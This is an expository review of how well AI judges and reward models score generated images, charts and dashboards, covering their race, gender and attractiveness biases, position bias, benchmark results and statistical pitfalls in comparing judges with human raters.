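Most evidence of social bias in image scores comes from preference-trained models such as PickScore and ImageReward, not from prompted judges. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on matched images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was unflattering, such as one describing a dishonest person.

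VQAScore, which queries a vision-language model, is the closest of these graders to a prompted judge. It ranked images of White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones. Across the graders, gender made the most difference when the prompt named an occupation. Faces scored higher for jobs done mostly by people of the same gender. The effect was weaker when the image also showed a uniform or workplace, perhaps because the grader then had better evidence of the job. The matched images sometimes differed in other small ways, such as earrings or the background, so race and gender may not account for every difference in score.

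Some biases come from the people whose ratings the models learn from. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces that they believed were AI-generated. Two faces in each set were real photographs, and people tended to rank the one they found more attractive above the other, even when the instructions asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference.

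The researchers then used an image editor to vary 40 facial attributes one at a time, which gave 16,000 images. For four of the five preference-trained models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score of all the attributes:

| Model | Correlation between attractiveness edit and score |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

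CLIP and an aesthetics predictor, neither of which was trained on human preferences, did not show this pattern. Editing a face to look more attractive might also have made the image cleaner, so Mannering and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness on each of two datasets. Better lighting in the photographs of attractive people could explain some of this correlation, but not the effect of the edits.

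High agreement with human ratings doesn't rule out a bias that people share. A judge that overrates images with attractive faces may agree with people more closely because they overrate them too. A paired test can reveal the bias, and asking human raters about image quality instead of personal preference should reduce it in their ratings.

Prompted judges may be less affected by attractiveness, but the evidence is limited. Hwang and colleagues applied a beauty filter to FRAME's pictures of people. Four of the eight judges gave higher average scores and four gave lower ones, with changes from −8.3% to +3.8%. The filter may have been too subtle. FRAME also mainly tests whether a picture matches its prompt, so a rubric that includes visual appeal could produce a different result.

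*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested prompted judges on 300 prompts about particular cultures. The judges chose one image from several candidates, and people rated the images separately. Images chosen by a 4-billion-parameter judge had slightly higher stereotype ratings. Seo could no longer detect the increase after combining that judge's choices across different image orders, and did not detect it with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge had a strong position bias, so the apparent social bias may have come mostly from the order of the images rather than the people in them.

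Judges can also be inaccurate on cultural content without favouring any group. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), human raters' scores for images from culturally specific prompts had a correlation of only 0.38. VIEScore, the best of the automatic graders, was still below that figure, and all the graders matched people poorly on image quality. To find out whether a judge is biased against some cultures, a team would have to compare its errors across cultures.

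### Biased scores as training rewards

Even a small bias can build up when a judge's scores are used as the reward for training. If warm lighting adds 0.1 points to a score, images with warm lighting win slightly more often, and repeated training makes them more common. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't help, because the bias favours some candidates over others. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the random starting point of each image to raise its score from HPS, a preference-trained model, using prompts that didn't mention race. On average, 89% of the images that an automatic classifier had labeled as showing non-White people were labeled as showing White people afterwards. Mannering and colleagues used the same method with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", and predicted attractiveness for the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. They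 also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1's scores, and its faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. A second judge may not catch such changes. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compared judges with people on generated images, a judge from another model family made the same kind of error as the main judge, and a judge four times as large didn't solve the problem. A team should therefore run paired tests on the judge before training and have people look at samples during training.

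## Judging charts and dashboards

A chart can look excellent and still be wrong. If a program plots sales of 40 where the table has 60, the bar, axis and label can all agree with one another, and nothing in the picture shows the error. A judge can check a generated portrait against its prompt alone, but to catch this error it needs the data behind the chart. *Raiven* (2026), a paper on a system that makes visualizations from written requests, classes invented values as a correctness failure rather than a visual one, because they can lead to flawed research or a wrong diagnosis.

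Charts are easier to check than other generated images because software draws them from data. A team can check many of their properties exactly, without using a model to grade them.

### What code can check

VisEval, a 2024 benchmark, tests how well models turn questions about a database into charts, using 2,524 requests with known correct answers. *NVAGENT* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses VisEval to test its own chart-making system and describes the benchmark's checks, which cover most of the questions in this table.

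| Question about the chart | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the code run and draw something? | Run it |
| Is it the right type of chart? | Compare it with the correct answer |
| Do the plotted values match the data? | Compare them with the result of a correct query |
| Are the bars or points in the requested order? | Compare the order |
| Does any text overlap or run off the edge? | Partly by code, from the positions of the elements |
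| Are the scale and tick marks sensible? | By code for simple rules, such as bars starting at zero, and otherwise by eye |
| Is the chart easy to read? | Ask a person or a model judge |

In VisEval, a vision-language model rates readability only for charts that can be drawn and that answer the request. Charts that fail either check get a quality score of zero, and the others keep their readability score. The nvAgent results show why these checks should come first. The table covers requests that need data from several tables, and every system uses GPT-4o to generate the charts.

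| System | Charts that passed the checks | Readability of those charts, out of 5 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Vis | 1.4% | 3.76 | 0.05 |
| LIDA | 1.6% | 3.62 | 0.06 |
| nvAgent | 81.1% | 3.61 | 2.93 |
| CoML4Vis | 71.8% | 3.45 | 2.48 |

On readability alone, Chat2Vis would win, even though nearly all its charts either failed to appear or didn't answer the question.

*AIDABench* (2026) scores charts more leniently. Its judge uses one checklist for correctness and another for readability, and the final score is 0.7 times the share of correctness items passed plus 0.3 times the share of readability items passed. A chart that passes every readability item but no correctness items would therefore get 0.3. Its rule that an item counts as failed if the judge can't verify it from the chart is worth copying.

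Open-ended questions are harder to check exactly because they have no single correct chart. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) adapted VisEval's tasks into open-ended questions and had GPT-5.1 score each chart once, from the question and the picture. The study didn't measure whether people agreed with those scores. A judge without the underlying data can detect a missing axis label, but it can detect a wrong total only if something else in the picture contradicts it.

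A team that has the data and the image but not the plotting code can check the chart by having a model read its values back into a table. *ChartNet* (2026) tests models on this task, with GPT-4o grading the tables. GPT-4o's grades correlated with a human rater's at 0.86 for the best model's tables and 0.62 for a weak model's, and GPT-4o was slightly too lenient on poor tables. Using code to compare the table with the original data would avoid this leniency, but if the model misread a bar, the chart would still appear to be wrong. A team can also show the judge a correct version of the chart next to the generated one, as *SciVisAgentBench* (2026) does for scientific visualizations.

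### Human scores for 3,090 visualizations

Readability and design still need a judgment. *VISJUDGE-BENCH* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) compared model judges with people on 1,041 single charts, 1,024 groups of charts and 1,025 dashboards. The images came from web searches, some of which included words such as "cluttered" and "misleading" to find bad charts as well, so people probably made most of them, not chart-generating models.

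Each visualization has scores from 1 to 5 on six criteria: data fidelity, readability, insight, design style, composition and color. GPT-4o adapted the question and the description of each score level to the chart. For a bar chart of injuries, a 1 on data fidelity meant major distortions such as a cut-off axis, and a 5 meant bars strictly proportional to the values shown.

Three crowd workers, from a pool of 603 with at least a bachelor's degree, scored each visualization. Software then flagged large disagreements and suggested corrections, such as dropping an outlying rating. Three experts reviewed every case and could accept, change or reject the suggestions. They kept all the original ratings for about 73% of the visualizations. The scores mostly reflect the opinions of crowd workers, 59% of whom didn't work in data analysis or a related field, although Xie and colleagues call the result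 expert-annotated.

The researchers tested 12 general models on 648 of the visualizations and averaged three runs of each. The table shows seven of these models and a judge that the researchers trained.

| Judge | Correlation with people | Mean absolute error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.482 | 0.610 | 3.53 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.465 | 0.622 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.428 | 0.553 | 3.36 |
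| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.395 | 0.824 | 3.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.395 | 0.682 | 3.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.341 | 0.847 | 3.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.265 | 0.662 | 3.02 |
| Trained judge (from Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 0.687 | 0.421 | 3.11 |
| People | | | 3.13 |

Among the untrained models, GPT-4o's ranking of the visualizations was closest to the human ranking and GPT-5's scores were closest to the human scores, but neither model did well. The human scores have a standard deviation of 0.72, so giving every chart the mean human score of 3.13 would produce a mean squared error of about 0.52. GPT-5's error was only slightly lower, at 0.49, and the other 11 untrained models did worse than the constant score.

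Score inflation explains part of this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored charts about three quarters of a point too high on average, and many of their scores were close to 4. Subtracting GPT-4o's average excess of 0.40 from all its scores would lower its mean squared error from 0.58 to about 0.42, but wouldn't change how it ranks the charts.

A model's average score can be close to the human average even when its scores for individual charts are not. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean was only 0.11 below the human mean, yet it had the lowest correlation in the table. It gave one dashboard 2.94 because of a single inconsistency in the data, while people rated the dashboard 4.17. It gave a chart with two vertical axes 2.33 because of those axes, while people rated the chart 3.56.

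It's less clear how these judges compare with a typical person. A single crowd worker's ratings differed from the final scores by 0.55 to 0.59 points on average, about the same as GPT-5's. However, Xie and colleagues don't say whether the workers' figure is for overall scores or for single criteria, on which GPT-5's errors ranged from 0.65 to 0.86. Each worker's ratings also helped to set the final scores. They also don't report how well workers' ratings correlated with each other, so there is no human benchmark for GPT-5's correlation of 0.43.

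### Fidelity, composition and dashboards

The correlations for single criteria are lower still for most judges:

| Criterion | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fidelity | 0.381 | 0.255 | 0.574 |
| Readability | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.628 |
| Insight | 0.442 | 0.382 | 0.576 |
| Design style | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.568 |
| Composition | 0.277 | 0.276 | 0.513 |
| Color | 0.363 | 0.295 | 0.385 |

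Xie and colleagues conclude that models are relatively strong on fidelity and weakest on aesthetics. Composition was indeed the hardest criterion for most models to rank. But GPT-5 had its lowest correlation and largest error on data fidelity, the criterion that matters most if a chart will inform a decision.

The images came from the web without their source data, so raters and judges could check only for visible distortions, such as a truncated baseline or a misleading scale. Even a high correlation between their scores wouldn't show that a judge can detect false data.

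Some models often gave high fidelity scores to charts that had axes and a frame but no data. A team can test its judge for this fault by deleting the bars or lines from a few charts and checking that the fidelity score drops sharply.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored dashboards for data fidelity, their scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings (−0.03 and −0.01). This may be partly because the dashboards varied little in quality. People gave dashboards an average of 3.56, compared with 2.91 for single charts, and rated only 1.3% of dashboards below 2.

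The judges' explanations point to other causes. The judges tended to reward a tidy grid and a variety of chart types, even when the charts weren't clearly related. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes dismissed dense but useful dashboards as clutter. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models assess each panel separately rather than how the panels fit together.

### Training a judge on the human scores

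The trained judge in the tables learned from 2,163 of the rated visualizations through reinforcement learning. Most of its reward depended on how close each score came to the human one:

accuracy reward = exp(−|judge's score − human score| / 0.5)

An exact score earns 1, a score that is off by half a point earns 0.37, and one that is off by a full point earns 0.14. Training also helped three other small models, whose correlations with human ratings rose to between 0.61 and 0.66. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, went from 0.27 to 0.65. Much of the benefit came from the first thousand or so training examples, which is encouraging for teams that can't afford many human ratings.

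The comparison with GPT-5 favors the trained judge, however. The judge learned from the same pool of raters, the same kind of web images and the same GPT-4o-written rubrics used in the test, while GPT-5 had no examples of how those raters used the scale. The result shows that a small model can learn one group's standards, but not that it would beat GPT-5 on another company's charts.

Its overall correlation of 0.687 is also higher than its correlation within any one type: 0.577 on single charts, 0.565 on groups of charts and 0.375 on dashboards. This is probably partly because people gave dashboards higher scores, so a judge can raise its overall correlation by recognizing dashboards and scoring them higher.

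Xie and colleagues tried the judge in two existing systems. One of them, MatPlotAgent, writes code for a chart and revises it after feedback. They ran it with seven models writing the code and compared each result with a chart made without feedback. Quality scores ran from 0 to 100.

| Source of feedback | Average change in quality | Writing models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | −2.39 | 1 of 7 |
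| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | −0.61 | 3 of 7 |
| Trained judge | +6.07 | 7 of 7 |

Feedback from a poor judge produced worse charts than no feedback. But chart quality was scored by GPT-4o, following MatPlotAgent and its benchmark, MatPlotBench, which also use a model to score the finished chart. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings in the main test, and GPT-4o also wrote the rubrics used to train the trained judge. The charts may therefore have improved mainly in ways that raise GPT-4o's scores.

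The second test measured how often the first chart that HAIChart recommended for a dataset matched one a real user had created. The rate was 36.9% without a judge, 36.3% with the untrained 7B model, 39.1% with the untrained 72B model and 39.4% with the trained judge. Training a small model was still worthwhile, since it did as well as one ten times its size, but its advantage over the larger model nearly disappeared.

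### Narrower questions about readability

Judges agree with people somewhat better when the question is more specific. To choose a judge for VisEval's readability score, Ouyang and colleagues had five of the paper's authors rate 500 charts on the clarity of the colors, the title and axis labels, and the legend. GPT-4o-mini's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.65 with the human ratings, compared with 0.56 for the larger GPT-4o. With 500 charts, the gap is probably real, which suggests that the more expensive model isn't necessarily the better judge. The raters all belonged to one team and followed its instructions, which may have made their standard easier to match than that of the 603 crowd workers.

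Yes-or-no questions have done better still. *DEEPCHART* (2026) gives its judge only the chart and a list of such questions. On 180 charts, the judge's share of "yes" answers correlated at 0.94 with the share from human raters. The charts were chosen to span low, medium and high quality, which raises the correlation. The raters also saw only the chart, so neither they nor the judge could detect false data. Other judges might not do as well, since Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.42 to 0.76 when four judges were compared in pairs on individual questions.

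In *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark of realistic visualization work, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a weighted kappa of 0.82 with human raters on rubric items, compared with 0.90 between people. A model from the same family did worst at ranking charts in the VisJudge-Bench table. Detailed rubrics are the most likely reason for the better result in *DV-World*, although the two studies also used different charts and raters.

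### Reading a chart and judging it

A model judge can rate a chart's readability by trying to read it, but this works only if the charts that are hard for the model are also hard for people. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* by giving people and eight older models the same 851 questions about charts, from a collection of six tests called CHART-6.

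GPT-4V was the best model but did worse than people on most of the tests. It had particular trouble with stacked bars and icon arrays, which show proportions as rows of small symbols, but it beat people on bubble charts and stacked area charts. The questions that confused GPT-4V were often different from those that confused people. Verma and colleagues measured this by correlating the share of correct answers to each question between people and the model. GPT-4V's correlations on the six tests ranged from 0.21 to 0.55, while the human data were consistent enough to allow a correlation of 0.89 or more.

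Verma and colleagues note that newer models solve many such tasks. The newer models' success doesn't make their reading a better test of readability, because a model that reads every chart correctly makes no errors that could show which charts are hard for people.

Models that read charts well can still be bad at finding fault with them. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on new charts and questions modelled on a standard test of chart reading. The models scored above the human level. But they all did poorly when asked in neutral terms whether and how a chart was misleading, though Claude did better than the other two. Earlier studies had better results when the prompt pointed to particular tricks. A rubric should therefore name each trick to check for, such as a cut-off axis, an inverted scale or two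 vertical axes, and include sound charts to check for false alarms.

### Newer judges on flawed charts

*ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 26 judges on charts with known flaws. For the first part, Gemini 3 Pro altered the code of good charts to introduce one flaw at a time, such as a wrong color, a distorted scale or a label covering the data. Five experts kept 1,003 pairs in which one chart was clearly better. Judges saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they picked the better chart both times, so random guessing would score 25% and always picking the first chart would score zero.

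In the second part, judges accepted or rejected 650 charts that models had made by reproducing or editing existing charts. About half of the charts were good.

| Judge | Better chart picked in both orders | Good reproductions accepted | Flawed reproductions rejected | Good edits accepted | Flawed edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 95.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.7% | 64.7% | 83.7% | 90.7% | 69.6% |
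| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.9% | 61.5% | 81.1% | 84.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.6% | 72.1% | 56.1% | 87.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.9% | 95.5% | 32.7% | 56.4% | 58.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro was almost perfect at choosing between two charts, although it may have had an advantage because it had created the flaws. As a filter, it would let through 42% of the flawed reproductions. GPT-5.2 let through only 16% but rejected more than a third of the good ones. The two parts used different charts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of judging charts in pairs, but a team that needs a pass mark shouldn't rely on a judge's results from pairs.

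Many of the small models defaulted to choosing a chart by its position. DeepSeek-VL chose the first chart 99.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first and second charts equally often but still got only about half the pairs right, so an even split does not show that a model is accurate.

*Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) found similar position bias in small open models that grade text about charts, such as captions and answers to questions. It also measured length bias, or whether a judge's wrong choices tended to favor the longer answer. Lower figures are better in both columns.

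| Judge | Position bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.8 | 21.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 39.6 | 76.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 77.0 | not given here |

LLaVA-Critic-7B had the strongest length bias of all the judges, even though it agreed most often with the reference verdicts. Those verdicts came from GPT-4o and a larger LLaVA-Critic model, not from people. Two human raters checked a sample of 100 answers and differed from the reference models by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, so the reference verdicts were only a rough standard. ChartGemma, a model trained specifically on charts, got no credit because it couldn't follow the instructions or produce the required answer format.

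The high scores that some models gave to dashboards with many kinds of chart suggest that it's worth testing whether judges prefer crowded charts. Length bias in text doesn't prove that they do. One test would be to add a redundant panel to a dashboard and score it again.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), three judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order on 24 chart tasks, with Spearman correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which grades files AI agents produce in office work, found similar agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on visual output, at 0.87. But people's scores for 24 of the visual outputs had a correlation of −0.26 with Claude's, compared with 0.79 for 24 text outputs. With so few items, the true figure for visual output could be from about −0.6 to 0.2, which still rules out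 good agreement.

### Dashboards that respond to the user

A screenshot can't show whether a dashboard's filter works or whether clicking on one chart updates the others. VisJudge-Bench covers static images, so even its trained judge doesn't assess these interactions. In *DashArena* (2026), the model that builds a dashboard also submits a sequence of clicks and selections. The benchmark replays the sequence and gives the results to the judge as evidence for comparing two dashboards. The builder could choose a sequence that avoids the parts that don't work, so a team should add some actions of its own.

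*Dashboard2Code* (2026) scores how well models rebuild an existing dashboard in appearance and function. Three graduate students rated 90 attempts, and their ratings correlated at 0.65 with one another. A weighted combination of automatic measures correlated at 0.78 with their average rating. Checking function separately from appearance makes the score more useful, since a broken filter and an ugly layout need different repairs.

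Some teams use the prompt to prevent inflated dashboard scores. *NL2Dashboard* (2026) tells its judge to rate a screenshot from 1 to 5 and to pick the lower score when in doubt. This might help with a judge that scores too high, but it could worsen the errors of one like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already scored good dashboards too low. A team should check whether its judge scores dashboards too high or too low before adding such an instruction.

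## Testing a judge against human ratings

How well a judge agrees with human raters depends on the model, the prompt, the images and the raters, so a judge that did well in a published study can do badly on a team's own images. To find out, the team has to have people rate some of those images and compare their ratings with the judge's. A poorly designed comparison can easily make a judge look much better or worse than it is.

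### Designing the study

The images should be a random sample of what the judge will grade, covering every generator and type of prompt. Some studies sample by difficulty instead. *Generation Navigator* (2026), a system in which a judge guides an image generator, tested its judge on four groups of pairs, ranging from pairs with nearly equal scores to pairs with very different ones. The judge agreed with people on about 70% of the pairs with a clear preference. Sampling this way guarantees some hard cases, but the judge's score depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. A judge that is right on 90% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones gets 75% on an even mix, but only 63% if nine in ten pairs are close, as they may be when a team is choosing among similar candidates.

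A few hundred images are usually enough to measure how well a judge agrees with people. If the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings is 0.60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.79 with 30 images, from 0.46 to 0.71 with 100, and from 0.52 to 0.67 with 300.

At least three people should rate each image without knowing which generator made it or what score the judge gave. A small pilot can show whether the raters understand the instructions. In the pilot for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which covers text answers about images, some raters marked answers down over details that were unclear in the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers clarified what counts as a major error, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%.

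The team should then split the images into two parts, keeping all images made from the same prompt together. It can use one part to choose the judge's model, prompt, scale and examples, but must keep the other for a single final test. Otherwise the chosen judge's score will probably be too high, because it was picked partly by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 judge prompts that each match the human choice 70% of the time, and tests each on 200 pairs. If their errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 76%.

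Trained judges also need to be tested on pairs that were not in their training data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench, a test set of text answers about images, also appear in a popular training set. Models trained on that set got 80% of the shared pairs right, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had not been trained on those pairs. On the remaining pairs, the models trained on that set had no advantage.

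Before the final test, the team finalizes the prompt and settings and runs the judge exactly as it will be used in practice. It then compares the judge's scores with human ratings separately for each criterion and each generator. *GenExam* first checked its judge on 250 images from a single generator and later added images from five others. *GUI-GenBench* (2026), which tests generated pictures of user interfaces, used 100 images from each of five generators of very different quality. For every generator, the correlation between the judge's scores and the average of four experts' ratings was between 0.96 and 0.99. The paper notes that these correlations don't show that the scores themselves match or that the judge catches every interface error.

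### A wider range of quality raises the correlation

A judge can get a higher correlation without becoming more accurate if the test images differ more in quality. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error. Then

correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of quality among the images and e is that of the judge's errors. The table applies this to one imaginary judge with e = 0.8 on a five-point scale.

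| Test images | Spread of quality (s) | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar images from one good generator | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Images from several generators | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Everything from excellent to broken | 1.6 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

A few terrible images greatly raise the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. If a team starts with 100 images from the good generator and adds 20 that are three points worse, the correlation rises from 0.45 to about 0.83, but the judge still ranks the original 100 as badly as before.

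Multimodal RewardBench 2 shows a similar effect with real judges. Hu and colleagues compared the judges' results on pairs of images from the same generator with their results on pairs from different generators, whose images tend to differ more in quality.

| Judge | Generated images: same generator | Generated images: different generators | Edited images: same generator | Edited images: different generators |
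|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% | 71.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% | 64.5% | 70.5% |

A team that uses a judge to pick the best of several candidates, or to reward a generator during training, should look at how well the judge agrees with human ratings on outputs from the same generator. Reporting the standard deviation of the human scores next to the correlation lets readers see how widely those scores varied.

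### Averaging raters raises the correlation too

One person's rating reflects that person's taste and mistakes, which partly cancel out when many people's ratings are averaged. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) had four models rate the attractiveness of 102 photographed faces that 2,513 people had already rated. The researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice, and the faces are real rather than generated, but the unusually large number of raters makes the effect of averaging easy to see. Ratings from three of the models, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, correlated at 0.43 to 0.46 with those of single raters and at 0.74 to 0.76 with the average of all raters.

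A standard formula predicts this increase. If r is the judge's correlation with one rater and h is the correlation between two raters, the judge's correlation with the average of k raters is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × h))

In this study, h was 0.35. The table uses r = 0.45 for the judge. It also includes the result of comparing one more person with the same averages.

| Raters in the average | Judge | One more person |
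|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Thousands | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The last row matches what Grandas and colleagues measured, including the 0.59 for people. The same judge can therefore have a correlation of 0.60 with the average of three raters and 0.76 with the average of thousands.

The judge's result and the human ceiling must be measured against the same kind of average. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbots, compares its judge with the consensus of three raters but compares the raters only with one another in pairs, which gives the judge an advantage. *ImagenWorld* avoids this problem by comparing both the judge and a left-out rater with the average of the remaining raters. A study with only one rating per image, such as the test of StyleJudge, can't measure a human ceiling.

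*EditReward* treats the correlation of 0.42 between human raters of edited images as a practical upper bound for judges, but three of the four models exceeded the correlation between human raters for faces.

Averaging a judge's scores over repeated runs also improves its agreement with human ratings. Grandas and colleagues averaged 6 to 41 runs per model because some models' ratings varied a lot. Grok 4.20 needed the most runs, and its average had a correlation of 0.58 with the human average. Based on how much its ratings varied between runs, the estimated correlation for a single run is only about 0.34. A team that plans to call the judge once per image should test it with one call per image.

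### Mixed criteria and missing disagreements

Pooling scores across criteria can produce a correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings even when no single criterion shows one. Suppose people give images an average of 4 for legibility and 2 for composition, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each. A judge that scores at random around the same averages, with the same spread, has a correlation of zero on each criterion but 0.80 when the scores for both are pooled. Pooling different types of output can have a similar effect, as it probably did for the chart judge trained by Xie and colleagues. Pooling can also lower the correlation for a judge that ranks images well on every criterion but scores too high on one and too low on another.

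Adding up each image's scores across criteria also hides differences in agreement between those criteria. In *From Pixel to Coding* (2026), 12 experts and several models rated how well generated code reproduced 1,000 scientific figures. Gemini 3.5 Flash's total scores correlated with the experts' totals at 0.837. Agreement was higher on chart type and text than on style and data, so a high correlation between totals is weak evidence that a judge notices wrong data. Averaging the judges' scores gave a correlation of 0.826, slightly below that of the best single judge.

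Dropping the images that people disagree about makes a judge look better. *OmniGenBench* (2025) tested its scores only on images for which all three raters gave the same verdict. To measure the effect of such a filter, Kan and colleagues had three experts relabel the pairs in GenAI-Bench, an older set of human preferences, and kept only the pairs for which all three chose the original label. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.8%, and that of HPSv2, a much older preference-trained model, rose from 68.8% to 78.1%. Some of the increase is justified, because the original set contained wrong labels and mismatched images. But the filter also removed close calls, which a judge will still have to grade in practice.

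### Ranking images and ranking generators

Benchmarks are usually used to compare generators rather than individual images. Ku and colleagues tested GPT-4v against human ratings for both purposes. For individual images, they calculated the correlation between GPT-4v's scores and human scores within each generator and averaged the results. They also ranked the generators by GPT-4v's scores and compared that ranking with the human one. The table's last column, which is not from their paper, gives the chance that a random ranking would match the human ranking at least as well as GPT-4v's did.

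| Task | Generators | Single images | Ranking of generators | Chance of a random ranking doing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from text | 5 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 4% |
| Editing a marked area | 4 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Text-guided editing | 8 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 4% |
| New image of a given subject | 4 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 46% |
| Putting a given subject into a photograph | 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Combining two given subjects | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 17% |
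| Image guided by a sketch or similar input | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 50% |

The large gap between 0.90 and 0.20 comes from very little data. With five generators, GPT-4v swapped two neighbours in the ranking, which gives a correlation of 0.90. With four, it swapped two generators that were two places apart, which gives 0.20. Swapping neighbours instead would have given 0.80. If the swapped generators were about equally good, the swap might not be a mistake.

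A judge ranking at random would still match the human order of four generators one time in 24, and of three generators one time in six. LLaVA, a weak open model, perfectly ranked the three generators that combine two subjects, although its correlation with human ratings on single images was only 0.11. It ranked the four generators that edit a marked area in the exact reverse of the human order. GPT-4v's seven rankings together are stronger evidence, because all seven correlated positively with people's, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

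Averaging over many images helps a judge rank generators. Suppose the generators' average quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, images from the same generator vary by 0.5, and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 1. Across individual images, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with true quality. With 150 images per generator, the random error in each average score shrinks to about 0.08, and the average scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the generators' true averages.

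Suppose the judge is also biased toward some generators' styles, which adds a constant error to each generator's scores, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across generators. The correlation on single images barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.49, but the correlation between the averages falls to 0.69. More images won't raise it much, because the constant errors don't cancel out. A test on single images can therefore miss a bias that makes a leaderboard unreliable.

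With only a few generators, the differences in their average scores are more informative than their ranks. If people rate generator A 0.4 points above B and the judge rates it 0.1 above, the judge ranks them correctly but misses most of the difference. The judge's signed bias for each generator, which is its average score minus the average human score, shows which generators it overrates or underrates.

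### MJ-Bench and ImgEdit-Judge

Several public benchmarks test judges of generated images. For *MJ-Bench*, Chen and colleagues collected pairs of images in which one is better for a known reason, such as matching the prompt or not showing violence. The table shows results from the 2024 version, first with ties counted as errors and then with ties excluded. The bias test uses a different measure.

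| Judge | Fit to the prompt | Image quality | Safety | Bias test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% → 62.5% | 97.6% → 98.7% | 35.3% → 100% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4V | 66.1% → 67.0% | 90.4% → 96.5% | 26.5% → 97.6% | 79.0% |
| Gemini Ultra | 67.2% → 69.0% | 55.7% → 96.7% | 13.1% → 95.1% | 55.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 47.3% → 70.1% | 67.3% → 93.5% | 18.8% → 41.3% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.0% → 50.8% | 12.4% → 51.6% | 24.8% → 50.2% | 83.7% |

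GPT-4o was the best judge of image quality. On safety, it was right every time it had a preference, but it rated about 65% of the pairs as ties. Gemini Ultra was the best judge of fit to the prompt when ties counted as errors, and HPSv2.1 was the best when ties were excluded.

The quality test was easy because the researchers made the worse image by blurring the picture or by repainting part of a person, such as a hand or face, so that it looked distorted. GPT-4o scored 98.7% on this test, compared with 60.3% on the generated images in Multimodal RewardBench 2.

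In the bias test, the judge rated how likely the person in a picture was to have a certain job or education, and passed if it gave people of different groups similar scores. A judge that gave every picture the same score would therefore get a perfect result. LLaVA-1.5-7B ranked first on this test, even though its results on everything else were close to chance.

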